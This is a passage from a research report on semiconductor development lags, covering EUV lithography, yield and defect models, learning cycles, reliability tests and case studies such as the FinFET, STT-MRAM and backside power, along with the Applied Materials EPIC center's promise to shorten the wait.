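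However, the light source was too weak partly because the resists needed more light than planners had assumed. With the 5 mJ/cm² resist in their plans, and the 9 seconds of overhead per wafer that ASML later achieved, a source of about 40 watts would have been enough for 100 wafers an hour. Customers had that much power in 2014, three years before ASML reached 250 watts. Better resist chemistry could not have closed the whole gap, since some of the noise comes from the photons themselves. Still, the shortfall in the resists had made the power target for the source several times higher, which can happen whenever several new parts depend on each other.

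Even with a brighter source, production would not have started immediately. Benschop says chipmakers needed one or two nodes after the machine's launch to learn to use it and to adapt their masks, resists and design software. If ASML had delivered 250 watts in 2012 as planned, volume manufacturing might have begun around 2015, still about nine years after the research machines.

EUV seems a fair comparison for a technology that needs several new parts from different suppliers and has to compete with an older method that keeps improving. The 13 years from a usable machine to volume manufacturing are more relevant here than the 33 years from the first image, because much of that longer period passed before anyone needed EUV. EUV is a poor comparison for a device that an existing fab can make with its existing tools. Even EUV had an advantage that some new technologies lack, since each machine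 came with its own light source and could fit into an existing fab, as the ChipHistory recollection *Nat Ceglio* points out.

EUV eventually reached volume manufacturing, but two other candidates never did. Researchers worked on X-ray proximity printing, which holds the mask just above the wafer, from the early 1980s until they gave up around 2000. In its roadmaps, the industry first expected lithography with 157 nm light in 2007 and then in 2009, before dropping it.

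## What fills the years between a working device and a working production line?

EUV lithography was delayed mainly by the lack of a bright enough light source. In most technologies the delay has several causes, and it can be long even when the device already works. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips, had working 2 nm gate-all-around transistors in July 2025, 12 days after its first batch of wafers entered the line, according to Converge Digest (2025). But it did not plan to start mass production until 2027.

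### Defects

One fault can ruin a chip, so a large chip needs a much cleaner process than a small one. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, start from a chip with *n* components, each of which has a small probability *p* of being faulty. If faults occur independently, the chance that every component works is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a very large *n* and a very small *p*, this is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where *np* is the average number of faults per chip. That average is also the chip's area, *A*, multiplied by the number of defects per unit area, *D*. The yield is therefore

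*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a chip of 8 square centimeters, about the size of the largest AI processors, has 0.8 defects on average, and the yield is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. At 1 defect per square centimeter, the yield is e^(−8), or about 0.03%, which is one working chip in 3,000. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 88 chips of this size, so the fab would have to process more than 30 wafers to get one good chip.

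The formula is too pessimistic for large chips because defects tend to cluster. A cluster ruins a few chips several times over and spares the others. Bogdanov and colleagues give the usual correction,

*Y* = (1 + *A* × *D* / *a*)^(−*a*)

where a smaller *a* means stronger clustering. Typical values run from about 0.3 to 7. Cost models still use this version, including the one in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026). The last column of the table uses *a* = 2 as an example.

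| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 51% |

Clustering makes the worst case look a hundred times better, but a yield of 4% is still too low for almost any product.

Leading fabs do reach 0.1 defects per square centimeter. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC's 7 nm process had a density of 0.09 three quarters after volume manufacturing began, and that its 5 nm process was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020. The first 5 nm products were smartphone processors, which are small enough to have acceptable yields at higher defect densities. A manufacturer can therefore sell small chips from a process that still has too many defects for large ones.

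A new transistor does not always bring more defects. Two quarters before mass production, TSMC's 2 nm process had fewer defects than its three FinFET predecessors had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. This comparison covers only the last months of development, after engineers had solved the worst problems.

Low yield is also expensive. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, compared eight processes for making memory chips, assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. Each chip cost about $15 before yield losses. Poor yield made one early producer's chips almost $14 more expensive than the best producer's, and another's initial yield was so low that the gap was over $1,465. Memory prices fell so quickly, however, that arriving late usually cost more than starting with a poor yield.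 Companies therefore have good reason to begin production before a process is perfect.

### Learning cycles

Engineers reduce defects by running experiments. In each cycle they plan a change, set it up, run wafers and analyze the results to decide what to try next. Running the wafers takes the longest. Yinug says in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that a wafer can go through 1,400 steps, taking about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks in advanced processes. Ishimaru (2024), in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, puts the time for the most advanced wafers at nearly six months.

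Wafers spend most of the production cycle waiting for a machine, according to EmbeddedRelated. A fab can therefore speed up an urgent batch, or "hot lot", by moving it to the front of every queue. Bohn and Lapré estimate in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* that this roughly halves the cycle time, though a cycle still usually takes more than a month and the other batches wait longer.

The table shows how long 20 or 40 cycles take when each depends on the result of the one before, excluding time for planning and analysis. The cycle counts are illustrative, not taken from a real project. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* that Rapidus gives 120 days as typical for 2 nm chips, and that in 2025 the company promised the two shortest times in the table.

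| Time per cycle | Cycles per year | Years for 20 cycles | Years for 40 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 120 days | 3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 60 days (a hot lot at half of 120) | 6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 50 days (promised) | 7 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 15 days (promised for hot lots) | 24 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Running batches in parallel helps with some of this. Bohn and Lapré say that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at once. Suppose engineers face 20 questions, each with 50 possible answers. Testing one answer at a time would take 1,000 cycles, or more than 300 years at 120 days each. Testing all 50 together cuts this to 20 cycles. More batches cannot cut it further if each question arises only from the answer to the previous one. In Intel's work on high-k gates, for example, engineers discovered the problem with the gate only after they had fixed the insulating film.

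A "short loop" saves time by running only part of the process. In Bohn and Lapré's example, a chip has 30 layers that take two days each, and engineers suspect a fault in layer 10. A test that runs through all the layers takes 60 days. If the engineers split a batch that has already reached layer 9, they save 18 days. If they can also measure the effect right after layer 10, they need only a few days. The result is also clearer, because variation from the remaining 20 layers does not obscure it. But they have to know what to measure and be confident that the change will not cause trouble in a later layer.

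Laboratory experiments are faster still, but their results may not hold in a factory. Bohn and Lapré describe the steel-wire maker Bekaert, where findings from the central laboratory on average slowed learning in the plants because the laboratory was too different from them. Chipmakers have a similar problem. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what engineers learn during development applies only to the plant where they learned it. Rapidus based its process on one that IBM had announced in 2021, but it still sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it, and about 80 of them later worked on transferring and tuning it in Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

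### Variation across billions of devices

Researchers can judge a new transistor from a few hundred samples, but a processor contains billions of them. If a chip has a billion transistors and no spares, a 90% yield requires that no more than about one transistor in ten billion fall outside its limits. If the threshold voltages follow a bell curve, those limits must be more than six standard deviations from the average. A researcher who measures a thousand devices will rarely see one beyond four standard deviations, so even an excellent laboratory result reveals little about the rare devices that would make a chip fail.

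Some variation comes from the impurity atoms that chipmakers add to silicon to set a transistor's threshold voltage, because the atoms land at random. In an interview for *Experts : Intel's Tri-gate Not Easy to Match* (Lammers, 2011), former Intel manager Scott Thompson described fins that get 50 of these atoms and others that get 100. If the average were 75, the standard deviation would be about 9, and several million fins in every billion would fall outside the range from 50 to 100. More precise machines do little to reduce this variation. Kaizad Mistry, who managed Intel's 22 nm program, said the company reduced it by choosing a transistor that needs fewer impurities.

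Other variation comes from the machines, and engineers can reduce it with tighter control, as Intel did for its fins. Appleyard and colleagues also report that errors in a step's settings are a more serious problem in new processes than in mature ones.

Thompson estimated that Intel had needed a team of perhaps more than 1,000 people, hundreds of thousands of wafers and over $2 billion. He expected competitors to need more than five years to catch up, but Samsung and TSMC took three to four, so he may have overestimated the difficulty.

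Designers can also add spare parts or error correction so that a chip still works with a few bad devices. This suits memory and chips with many identical blocks, and it can bring a technology to market sooner when its devices vary from one to the next.

### Reliability tests

Before selling a new kind of chip, the maker has to show that it will last, often for ten years. Engineers age samples faster by running them hot, and often at a higher voltage. For many kinds of failure, heat speeds up aging by a factor of

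exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1 / *T*₁ − 1 / *T*₂)]

where *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *E*, the activation energy, is the energy barrier that atoms or charges have to overcome for the damage to progress. Engineers often assume 0.7 electronvolts. A chip that normally runs at 55 °C then ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C, and ten years of use takes 47 days, or just under seven weeks.

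The result depends heavily on *E*. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22 and the same test covers less than three years. Engineers have decades of data for familiar materials, but for a new one they first have to find out how it fails and then test it at several temperatures. They can't speed this up with extreme heat, because it can cause failures that would never happen in use.

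A failed test can also mean making a new batch in the fab. That takes 120 days, and testing it takes another 47, so each round lasts about five and a half months and three rounds take well over a year. Intel spent about a year on the yield and lifetime of its high-k transistors before committing to them. That fits this estimate, although it is unclear how much of the year went on lifetime alone.

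In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) warns against confusing these tests with production screening, a much quicker check of each finished chip for defects. Faster screening lowers production costs, but it cannot show how a new material will age.

### Missing partner technologies

A working device may still need a machine, wafer or material that nobody sells yet. A lack of suitable wafers delayed the planar transistor that competed with the FinFET, and the lack of a suitable light source delayed EUV lithography.

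Appleyard and colleagues divide a process into modules, groups of steps such as etching or lithography. Modules a fab already runs are the easiest to use, although they can interact with new ones in unexpected ways. New modules on existing machines are harder, and new modules on new machines are the hardest, because engineers must also learn how the machine behaves. One fab manager told them, "Every new module will have at least one major problem to solve." In their data, processes with a larger share of new steps took longer to develop. Mistry said Intel was confident in its FinFET partly because it needed no radically different equipment.

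A new step may also need a new machine because the laboratory version is too slow. Panaman (2025), in *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization*, points out that a laboratory can adjust a manual step over days or weeks, while a fab needs results in seconds. Panaman's employer, a materials supplier, sells help with this problem, but few people in the industry would dispute the point.

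A technology that needs several new parts is much more likely to be delayed. If each of five suppliers has an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year, and their progress is independent, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%. With ten suppliers it is 11%.

### Design tools, libraries and software

Before chip designers can use a new process, they need the manufacturer's process design kit, which contains layout rules and transistor models, along with libraries of ready-made circuits. The kit's data come from running wafers through the line, as Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* explains, so the manufacturer cannot finish the kit until the line is running. Rapidus planned to have its kit ready in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Ishimaru says that a specialized chip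 takes about three years from concept to shipment. A customer who waited for the kit and then took three years would ship in early 2029, about two years after the planned start of production. Customers can start earlier with preliminary kits, but they risk having to redo some of the work.

A new transistor can also make old designs unusable. Thompson expected the layout rules for Intel's FinFETs to prevent the reuse of existing circuits. Joanne Itow of Semico Research reported that Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries put the cost of libraries and other design support at $250 million in 2011, on top of $1 billion to $2 billion for the process.

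A processor made with FinFETs can run the same programs as an older processor, so software matters less for a new transistor than for a chip that computes in a different way, which may need new compilers and programs. Appleyard and colleagues say that competition among processors depends partly on the software already available for each design, so a better chip can lose to one with more software.

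AI is speeding up parts of this work. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, reports that AI agents made one design and verification task up to 50 times faster. Wang calculates how such gains could affect a whole chip project, using explicit but hypothetical assumptions. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but manufacturing barely changes, so the whole project becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Much faster design may therefore shorten the project only modestly.

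### Adoption windows

Manufacturers make large changes when they introduce a new process node, and they fix the main features years ahead. Mistry said in May 2011 that Intel had committed to its FinFET about four years earlier, while Bohr dated the commitment a year later than Mistry did. With Intel's two-year cycle of new nodes, a technology ready just in time for such a decision reaches production three or four years later, and one that just misses it takes five or six.

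New transistor designs get fewer chances to enter production than this suggests. TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors about ten years after it switched to FinFETs. It releases new versions of its processes much more often, but these usually leave little room for fundamental changes. Its N2P process keeps the design rules of N2, its first 2 nm process, and could be the version most 2 nm customers adopt, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*.

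Manufacturers have good reason to limit the number of changes. Appleyard and colleagues found that introducing a new process can reduce the yield and output of older products in the same fab. Customers also want to reuse their designs for as long as possible.

A technology can avoid much of this wait if it does not need to be built into a leading-edge process. A company can make a separate chip on an older line and connect it to an ordinary processor, as long as someone wants to buy the chip.

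### Waiting for the old technology to run out

Companies seldom replace a method that still works and keeps improving. Switching requires new equipment, creates new problems and lowers yields at first, so it makes financial sense only when the next improvement to the old technology would cost even more. By 2011, according to Bartlett, the cost of printing layers in two exposures was making it easier for EUV to compete.

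The histories of the FinFET, 3D NAND and EUV all fit this explanation, but it is hard to prove. A company that says it had no need for a technology may also have been unable to make it. Toshiba's late start with 3D NAND fits the explanation most clearly, but slower engineering may account for part of that delay.

The search for a successor to CMOS has lasted even longer. Adrienne Downey of Semico Research reported in 2011 that the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, a university program backed by American chip companies, aimed to have a demonstrable solution by 2020. In 2026, chipmakers still make almost all digital chips in CMOS. A new device has to outperform CMOS to replace it, so probably the new devices were not good enough and CMOS also improved too much to be worth replacing.

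It would be a mistake to treat these waiting years as entirely wasted, since gate-all-around transistors owe most of their manufacturing steps to them.

### What money can shorten

Money helps most when it pays for people and equipment that can work in parallel. Appleyard and colleagues report that a new process improved faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments, not just when the fab made more wafers. Fabs also did better with a dedicated development line, especially one on the same site as the production line with identical equipment. This evidence comes from real factories, but from the 1990s, and large differences between companies remained unexplained. Assigning engineers to a new process can also slow the improvement of other processes.

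| Cause | Can money shorten it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Partly, with more engineers and better inspection | Strong: yield models and factory data |
| Learning cycles | Partly, by testing more options at once and shortening each cycle | Strong for cycle times, weak for how many cycles a technology needs |
| Variation | Partly, but random atoms may require a different device | Moderate: sound statistics and interviews with engineers |
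| Reliability tests | Very little, since extra samples do not age faster | Strong for the length of a test, weak for its share of the total delay |
| Missing partner technologies | Often, if someone pays suppliers early enough | Moderate: a few well-documented cases |
| Design support | Mostly, although the final kit needs data from the line | Moderate: industry estimates |
| Adoption windows | Little, unless the technology can use a separate line | Moderate: mainly Intel and TSMC |
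| Lack of need | Hardly at all, except through subsidies or buyers who will pay more | Moderate: many consistent cases, but no clean test |

Shortening the learning cycle may be the most valuable improvement. *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing* (Weber, 2002) presents a numerical model in which the speed of yield learning affected profit more than any other factor. Rapidus hopes to gain speed by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Ishimaru cites a simulation from 2000 in which this cut the cycle time by 40%, or by 60% with batches of 13 wafers instead of 25. The promised reduction from 120 days to 50, or 58%, is at least consistent with the simulation. The drawback is that some machines process fewer wafers and each chip may cost more. Rapidus has yet to show that the method works in volume manufacturing.

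Leading manufacturers have strong reasons to pay for speed, but they still need several years. Intel took about three years from commitment to production for both high-k metal gates and FinFETs. Bartlett's figure for developing a process at GlobalFoundries was three to four years. A small company with too few engineers or too little access to a fab could probably save a lot of time with more money. For a large manufacturer that has committed to a new transistor, three years may be close to the minimum unless learning cycles become much shorter.

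## What is the typical lag, and is it getting shorter?

Across eleven technologies, the median lag to volume manufacturing is 18 years from the first demonstration and 5 years from the demonstration of a manufacturable version. The total lag varied far more than the last stage, between commitment and volume manufacturing, which took about three years in several cases. A few recent technologies arrived quickly, but they are weak evidence that the lag is getting shorter.

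### A median of 24.5 years

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists six improvements to the transistor or to the way factories print it. Sanders researched possible successors to the silicon transistor as a doctoral student. Long lags support the essay's argument that transformative AGI is unlikely to arrive by 2043. The table compares the essay's figures with lags measured from the demonstration of a manufacturable version.

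| Technology | First prototype, per Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Volume manufacturing, per Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Their lag (years) | Lag from manufacturable demonstration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1991 or 1992 | 2003 | 12 | about 5 |
| Immersion lithography | 1989 | 2007 | 18 | about 4 |
| FinFET | 1987 | 2011 | 24 | about 13 |
| EUV lithography | early 1990s | 2020 | 25 | about 13 |
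| Gate-all-around | 1988 | 2022 | 34 | about 5 |
| High-k insulators | 1967 | 2007 | 40 | a little over 4 |
| Median | | | 24.5 | about 5 |

The median falls by almost 80%. High-k insulators change the most, because the shorter lag leaves out the decades when nobody needed them.

Small changes to the starting dates also affect the median. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measure the EUV lag from when companies began to invest seriously, but the other rows in their table start from a prototype. Starting from Kinoshita's 1986 images would make the EUV lag 34 years and raise their median to 29. Their table also mentions two later starting points, the 1998 Berkeley FinFET and ASML's 2006 EUV prototype. Changing only those two dates would give a median of 16.

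The second median also depends on when gate-all-around transistors are judged to have reached volume manufacturing. If that happened only with TSMC in late 2025, their lag is over eight years and the median rises to about six and a half years.

### Copper wiring, immersion lithography and two magnetic devices

Six cases are very few, and five of them concern the transistor itself or EUV. Adding copper wiring, immersion lithography, a magnetic memory and a disk-drive sensor covers a wider range of technologies, though some of their dates could be off by a year or so.

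IBM sold its first processors with copper wiring in 1998, about 13 years after it began working on the technology in the 1980s and five years after it reported several layers of such wiring in 1993. Copper replaced aluminum, which had connected transistors since the 1960s. It has nearly 40% less resistance, but its atoms spread into silicon and ruin transistors, and it is very hard to etch with the gases used for aluminum. IBM's engineers therefore cut trenches into the insulator, lined them with a barrier that copper cannot cross, filled them with copper and polished away the excess. IBM announced a full manufacturing process in 1997.

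*Immersion lithography* puts water between the lens and the wafer. Light of 193 nm has a wavelength of about 134 nm in water, so it can print finer lines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trace the idea to a 1984 patent and the first prototype to 1989. The industry had little use for it until the early 2000s, when lithography with 157 nm light ran into problems. Burn Lin of TSMC pointed out in 2002 that 193 nm light in water would do better than 157 nm light in air. ASML had a prototype in 2003, adapted from an existing machine, and chipmakers were using the method in volume by 2007. The lag to volume use was 18 years from the 1989 prototype and about four years from ASML's.

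STT-MRAM is a memory that keeps its data without power. Each cell has two magnetic layers separated by an insulator about a nanometer thick. Electrons tunnel through the insulator more easily when the two layers are magnetized in the same direction, so the chip can read the stored bit by measuring the cell's resistance. To write a bit, the chip flips the magnetization of one layer with a current of electrons whose spins mostly point in one direction. Theorists predicted this effect in 1996, and a group at Cornell used it to flip a magnet in 2000. Sony built a small memory chip in 2005. Everspin offered a product in 2012, but only in modest numbers. Samsung began shipping the memory inside other chips in 2019, which seems a better date for volume manufacturing. Using that date, the lag was 19 years from the Cornell device and 14 years from Sony's chip.

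*Tunnel-magnetoresistance heads* read the data on a hard disk, using almost the same pair of magnetic layers as STT-MRAM. The disk's magnetic field turns the magnetization of one layer, which changes the resistance that the drive measures. Groups at MIT and Tohoku University showed a large change in resistance at room temperature in 1995, and drives used such heads by about 2005. For an improved version with magnesium oxide as the insulator, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the time from breakthrough to mass production at about five years, and they name these heads as one of the few fast cases they could find.

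The two magnetic devices use the same effect, but it took about five years to reach disk heads and 14 to reach memory. Disk makers already built heads from stacks of very thin magnetic films, so they had to change only a few layers. The memory needed millions of nearly identical cells on top of a CMOS chip, each of which had to survive repeated writing. It also had to compete with flash and other memories that were cheaper and still improving.

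### Eleven technologies

The next table adds these four to the technologies covered earlier. For copper and high-bandwidth memory, the first date marks early research because no single published device makes a good starting point.

| Technology | First demonstration | Manufacturable demonstration | Volume manufacturing | Years from first | Years from manufacturable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | IBM, mid-1980s | IBM, 1993 | 1998 | 13 | 5 |
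| Strained silicon | Stanford, 1994 | Intel, 1999 | early 2004 | 10 | 5 |
| Tunnel-magnetoresistance heads | MIT and Tohoku, 1995 | magnesium-oxide version, 2004 | about 2005; magnesium-oxide version a few years later | 10 | 5 |
| Immersion lithography | MIT, 1989 | ASML, 2003 | 2007 | 18 | 4 |
| High-k metal gates | oxide insulators, 1967 | Intel, 2003 | late 2007 | 40 | 4 |
| FinFET | Hitachi, 1989 | Berkeley, 1998 | late 2011 | 22 | 13 |
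| 3D NAND | Tohoku, 2003 | Toshiba, 2007 | 2013 | 10 | 6 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Tohoku, 2000 | Samsung, 2009 | 2015 | 15 | 6 |
| EUV lithography | NTT, 1986 | ASML, 2006 | 2019 | 33 | 13 |
| STT-MRAM | Cornell, 2000 | Sony, 2005 | 2019 | 19 | 14 |
| Gate-all-around | Toshiba, 1988 | IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, 2017 | 2022 | 34 | 5 |
| Median | | | | 18 | 5 |
| Mean | | | | 20 | 7 |

Every technology here took at least about ten years to get from its first demonstration to volume manufacturing. Counting from the manufacturable demonstration, eight of the eleven took four to six years and the other three took 13 or 14, so the mean of seven years isn't typical of either group.

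The three slow cases were delayed for different reasons. EUV lacked a bright enough light source, STT-MRAM had strong competitors, and the FinFET was not adopted until flat transistors stopped improving. A developer with a manufacturable device should therefore probably plan for about five years, but allow for a real chance that it will take more than twice as long.

These medians are also uncertain because they come from only eleven cases. If the cases were random draws from all successful technologies, the range from the third-shortest lag to the third-longest would contain the true median about 93% of the time. That range is 10 to 33 years from the first demonstration and 5 to 13 years from the manufacturable one. The cases are not random draws, so the real uncertainty is larger.

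### The rule of 10 to 15 years

People in the industry often quote a rule of thumb instead. Futurum Group's *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap* puts the historical time from "ideation to commercialization" at 10 to 15 years. Other versions differ:

| Who gives the figure | What it covers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| C.C. Wei, head of TSMC | developing a new node, building the factories and ramping up | 5 to 7 |
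| Taiwanese press report on Applied Materials | a new material, from research to production | 8 to 12 |
| Applied Materials | "concept to commercialization" | 10 to 12 |
| Futurum Group | idea to commercialization | 10 to 15 |
| Sri Samavedam of imec | demonstrating a concept to manufacturing | about 20 |

Wei's figure comes from TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). The materials figure comes from 何's *應材斥資 50 億美元設矽谷研發中心 攜手台積電加速 AI 晶片創新* (2026), and Applied's own figure comes from Oreskovic's *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (2026). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Samavedam, who oversees CMOS research at imec.

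None of these sources is neutral. Applied Materials, the largest maker of chipmaking equipment, is promoting a research center that it says will shorten the lag, and a longer starting figure makes the reduction look bigger. Futurum advises technology companies and gives its figure in an article about the same center. Research centers such as imec depend on companies funding work many years before they can use it. Wei was speaking to investors, and a chipmaker being asked for more capacity has good reason to stress long timelines.

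Their figures are still plausible, and most of the disagreement comes from counting from different starting events. Samavedam's 20 years is close to the median of 18 years from the first demonstration. Wei's five to seven years covers the late stages, when the company already knows what it wants to build.

The 10-to-15-year rule fits neither median. It is too short for most technologies when counted from the first demonstration, and more so when counted from the idea. It fits better when counted from the start of a serious, funded program. By that measure, AMD took about 8 years on stacking, Samsung nearly 10 on 3D NAND, Intel 11 on high-k metal gates, and IBM about 13 on copper. The FinFET took 14 years from the Berkeley group's contract, and EUV took 22 from the founding of EUV LLC. The median of these six is 12 years. Someone applying the rule should therefore check whether anyone has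 started paying for development, because the 10 to 15 years may not have begun.

Samavedam also concluded from the 20-year figure that the transistor designs of 2047 have probably already worked in some laboratory. Tsu-Jae King Liu, who helped develop the FinFET at Berkeley, agreed. Sayeef Salahuddin, also at Berkeley and a co-inventor of another experimental transistor, did not think anyone had invented the transistor of 2047 yet. The table supports Samavedam's view for transistors. The fastest transistor change in the table, strained silicon, took about ten years and kept the flat transistor's shape.

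### Four recent arrivals

If the lag is getting shorter, technologies now entering production should show it.

*Backside power delivery* moves a chip's power wires underneath the transistors. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. As chips shrink, these layers get crowded, and some voltage is lost along the long, thin path the current takes. To put the power wires on the back, a factory builds the transistors, flips the wafer onto a second one for support, grinds away most of the original silicon and adds the wires from the other side.

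Imec showed working transistors powered from the back of the chip in 2022, and Intel presented a test chip that used the technique in complete processor cores in 2023. Chips made with Intel's 18A process, which also uses it, went on sale around the end of 2025. The lag was between three and four years from imec's transistors and somewhat over two from Intel's test chip.

TSMC is following with its A16 process, which connects the back wires directly to each transistor's source and drain. A16 should run 8–10% faster than N2P at the same power, or use 15–20% less power at the same speed, according to 李, in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. The article also reports that TSMC had finished developing and validating A16 and planned volume production for the fourth quarter of 2026. In mid-November, Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, still described A16 as a target that had brought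 in no revenue. TSMC, the second large manufacturer, could therefore be only about a year behind the first, compared with three or four years for each of the big transistor changes.

*Hybrid bonding* joins two chips without solder. The factory polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulators stick, and heats them so that the copper pads expand and fuse. The pads can sit much closer together than the microbumps in high-bandwidth memory. Ziptronix, a small American company, developed a version in the early 2000s, and Sony began using the technique in smartphone image sensors in 2016. AMD showed a processor with extra memory bonded on top in 2021 and sold it the following year. The lag was over ten years from Ziptronix's version to Sony's sensors, but about one year from AMD's prototype to its product, mostly because the technique was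 already in mass production elsewhere.

*High-NA EUV* uses the same 13.5 nm light as ordinary EUV but collects a wider cone of it, raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With a *k*₁ of 0.31, the smallest half-pitch falls from about 13 nm to under 8 nm. ASML printed its first fine lines with a complete machine in 2024, and Evertiq reported that Intel took the technology into volume manufacturing in July 2026. That is a lag of a little over two years, though counting from 1986 would give 40. But ASML and Zeiss had been developing the optics since the mid-2010s, and the new machine reused a working light source, resists and masks from the old one.

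There may be no equally easy successor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that ASML's technology chief said in 2022 he had long suspected this would be the last increase in numerical aperture.

*Co-packaged optics* converts electrical signals to light for fiber-optic links in the same package as a network switch's chip. Data centers usually do this conversion in modules plugged into the front of the switch, and sending the signals across the circuit board to reach those modules uses a lot of power. Intel demonstrated a working switch with co-packaged optics in 2020. Broadcom was delivering one to customers by 2024, and Nvidia announced its own in March 2025, with some models due in 2026. The lag is still open-ended, at six years or more, because early deliveries are not volume manufacturing.

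| Technology | Starting event | Status in late 2026 | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backside power delivery | imec's transistors, 2022 | in production at Intel, planned at TSMC | 3 to 4 |
| Hybrid bonding | Ziptronix, early 2000s | in volume since 2016 | over 10 |
| High-NA EUV | ASML's first machine prints lines, 2024 | in volume at Intel since July | a little over 2 |
| Co-packaged optics | Intel's switch, 2020 | early products | 6 or more |

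### Is there a trend?

The table includes only technologies that have reached volume manufacturing, so the most recently demonstrated ones always look fast, as backside power and High-NA EUV do. Anything first shown in 2020 and in volume manufacturing by 2026 must have taken six years or less. Technologies from 2020 that will take 15 years are not in the table yet.

Sorting the technologies by the year they reached volume manufacturing avoids this mistake and suggests that the lag is getting longer. Of the eleven in the table, the five that arrived between 1998 and 2007 took a median of 5 years from the manufacturable demonstration, while the six that arrived between 2011 and 2022 took 9.5. Counted from the first demonstration, the median rises from 13 years to about 20.

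This does not establish that lags are growing. Sorting by arrival date biases the comparison, because the chip industry was young in the 1990s and few ideas had been around for decades. The later group also includes EUV, whose lag is long enough to raise almost any average. If the four recent arrivals are added to the later group, its median lag after the manufacturable demonstration drops to about six years, barely longer than the earlier group's five.

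Comparing similar technologies is a little more informative, but it doesn't suggest that the industry has become generally quicker at introducing new ones. Gate-all-around transistors took about five years from the manufacturable demonstration, much less than the FinFET and about the same as high-k metal gates. High-NA EUV took far less time than EUV because it was an upgrade. A new technology moves quickly when most of its problems have already been solved for earlier ones, as they had been for gate-all-around transistors.

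Company leaders say the work is getting harder. Wei introduced the figure of five to seven years by saying that advanced processes keep getting more complex. Applied Materials (2023) told investors that growing complexity was "lengthening the time it takes to develop and commercialize new semiconductor technology". Both firms benefit from saying so, but chipmakers joined the effort Applied was promoting as a remedy, which they would hardly have done if they disagreed.

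### Applied Materials' promise to halve the wait

To shorten the lag, Applied Materials opened the Equipment and Process Innovation and Commercialization (EPIC) center in Sunnyvale, California, on October 12, 2026. The center has 600,000 square feet of floor space, including about four acres of clean room, and its total cost should reach $5 billion. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix are partners. The center does only research and will not make chips for sale.

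According to Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center*, research, equipment development and pilot production usually happen in different places, one after another, and each handoff adds delay. At EPIC, chipmakers' engineers will work next to Applied's on machines that are not yet on sale. Each chipmaker will have private space because several compete directly. A chipmaker can find out early that a promising material will not work in a real process, and Applied can learn what a machine needs to do before finishing its design.

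The promised saving has varied. In 2023 the company expected to save "several years", and Applied Materials (2026) repeated the phrase in February, when Samsung joined. In October Oreskovic reported a cut from 10 to 12 years to "as little as six", while 何 gave the goal as a cut of at least 30%. A 30% cut would leave seven to eight and a half years, still a large improvement. The two reports may not conflict, because "as little as six" describes the best case.

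Halving the total time would require cutting the early stages by more than half. Suppose a technology now takes 12 years, and the last three are spent going from commitment to volume manufacturing, as they were at Intel. If those three years stay the same, reaching a total of six means cutting the first nine years by two-thirds, to three. EPIC could plausibly shorten some of that time, especially by reducing the wait for new machines and the number of failed experiments, but it cannot do much about delays that occur because a chipmaker does not need the technology yet.

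The timing of new nodes could also limit the gain. Applied says EPIC works on technology three to four generations ahead of production. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in late 2025 and plans its next major node, A14, for 2028. At roughly three years per generation, work done now would reach production in 9 to 12 years. The center might make a technology ready sooner without manufacturers introducing nodes any faster. Even so, a technology that is ready early is less likely to miss its node and wait for the next one.

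There is no evidence yet for or against the claim. In early December 2026, the center had been open for less than two months. A technology that started there in October would reach the market in late 2032 even if it took only six years. A process that moves from EPIC into a customer's fab with unusually few changes might provide earlier evidence, if Applied publishes the starting date and also reports failed projects. The center itself ran slightly behind its original schedule. In 2023, Applied planned to finish it by early 2026 for up to $4 billion, with the scale depending on government support.

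### The technologies that are missing

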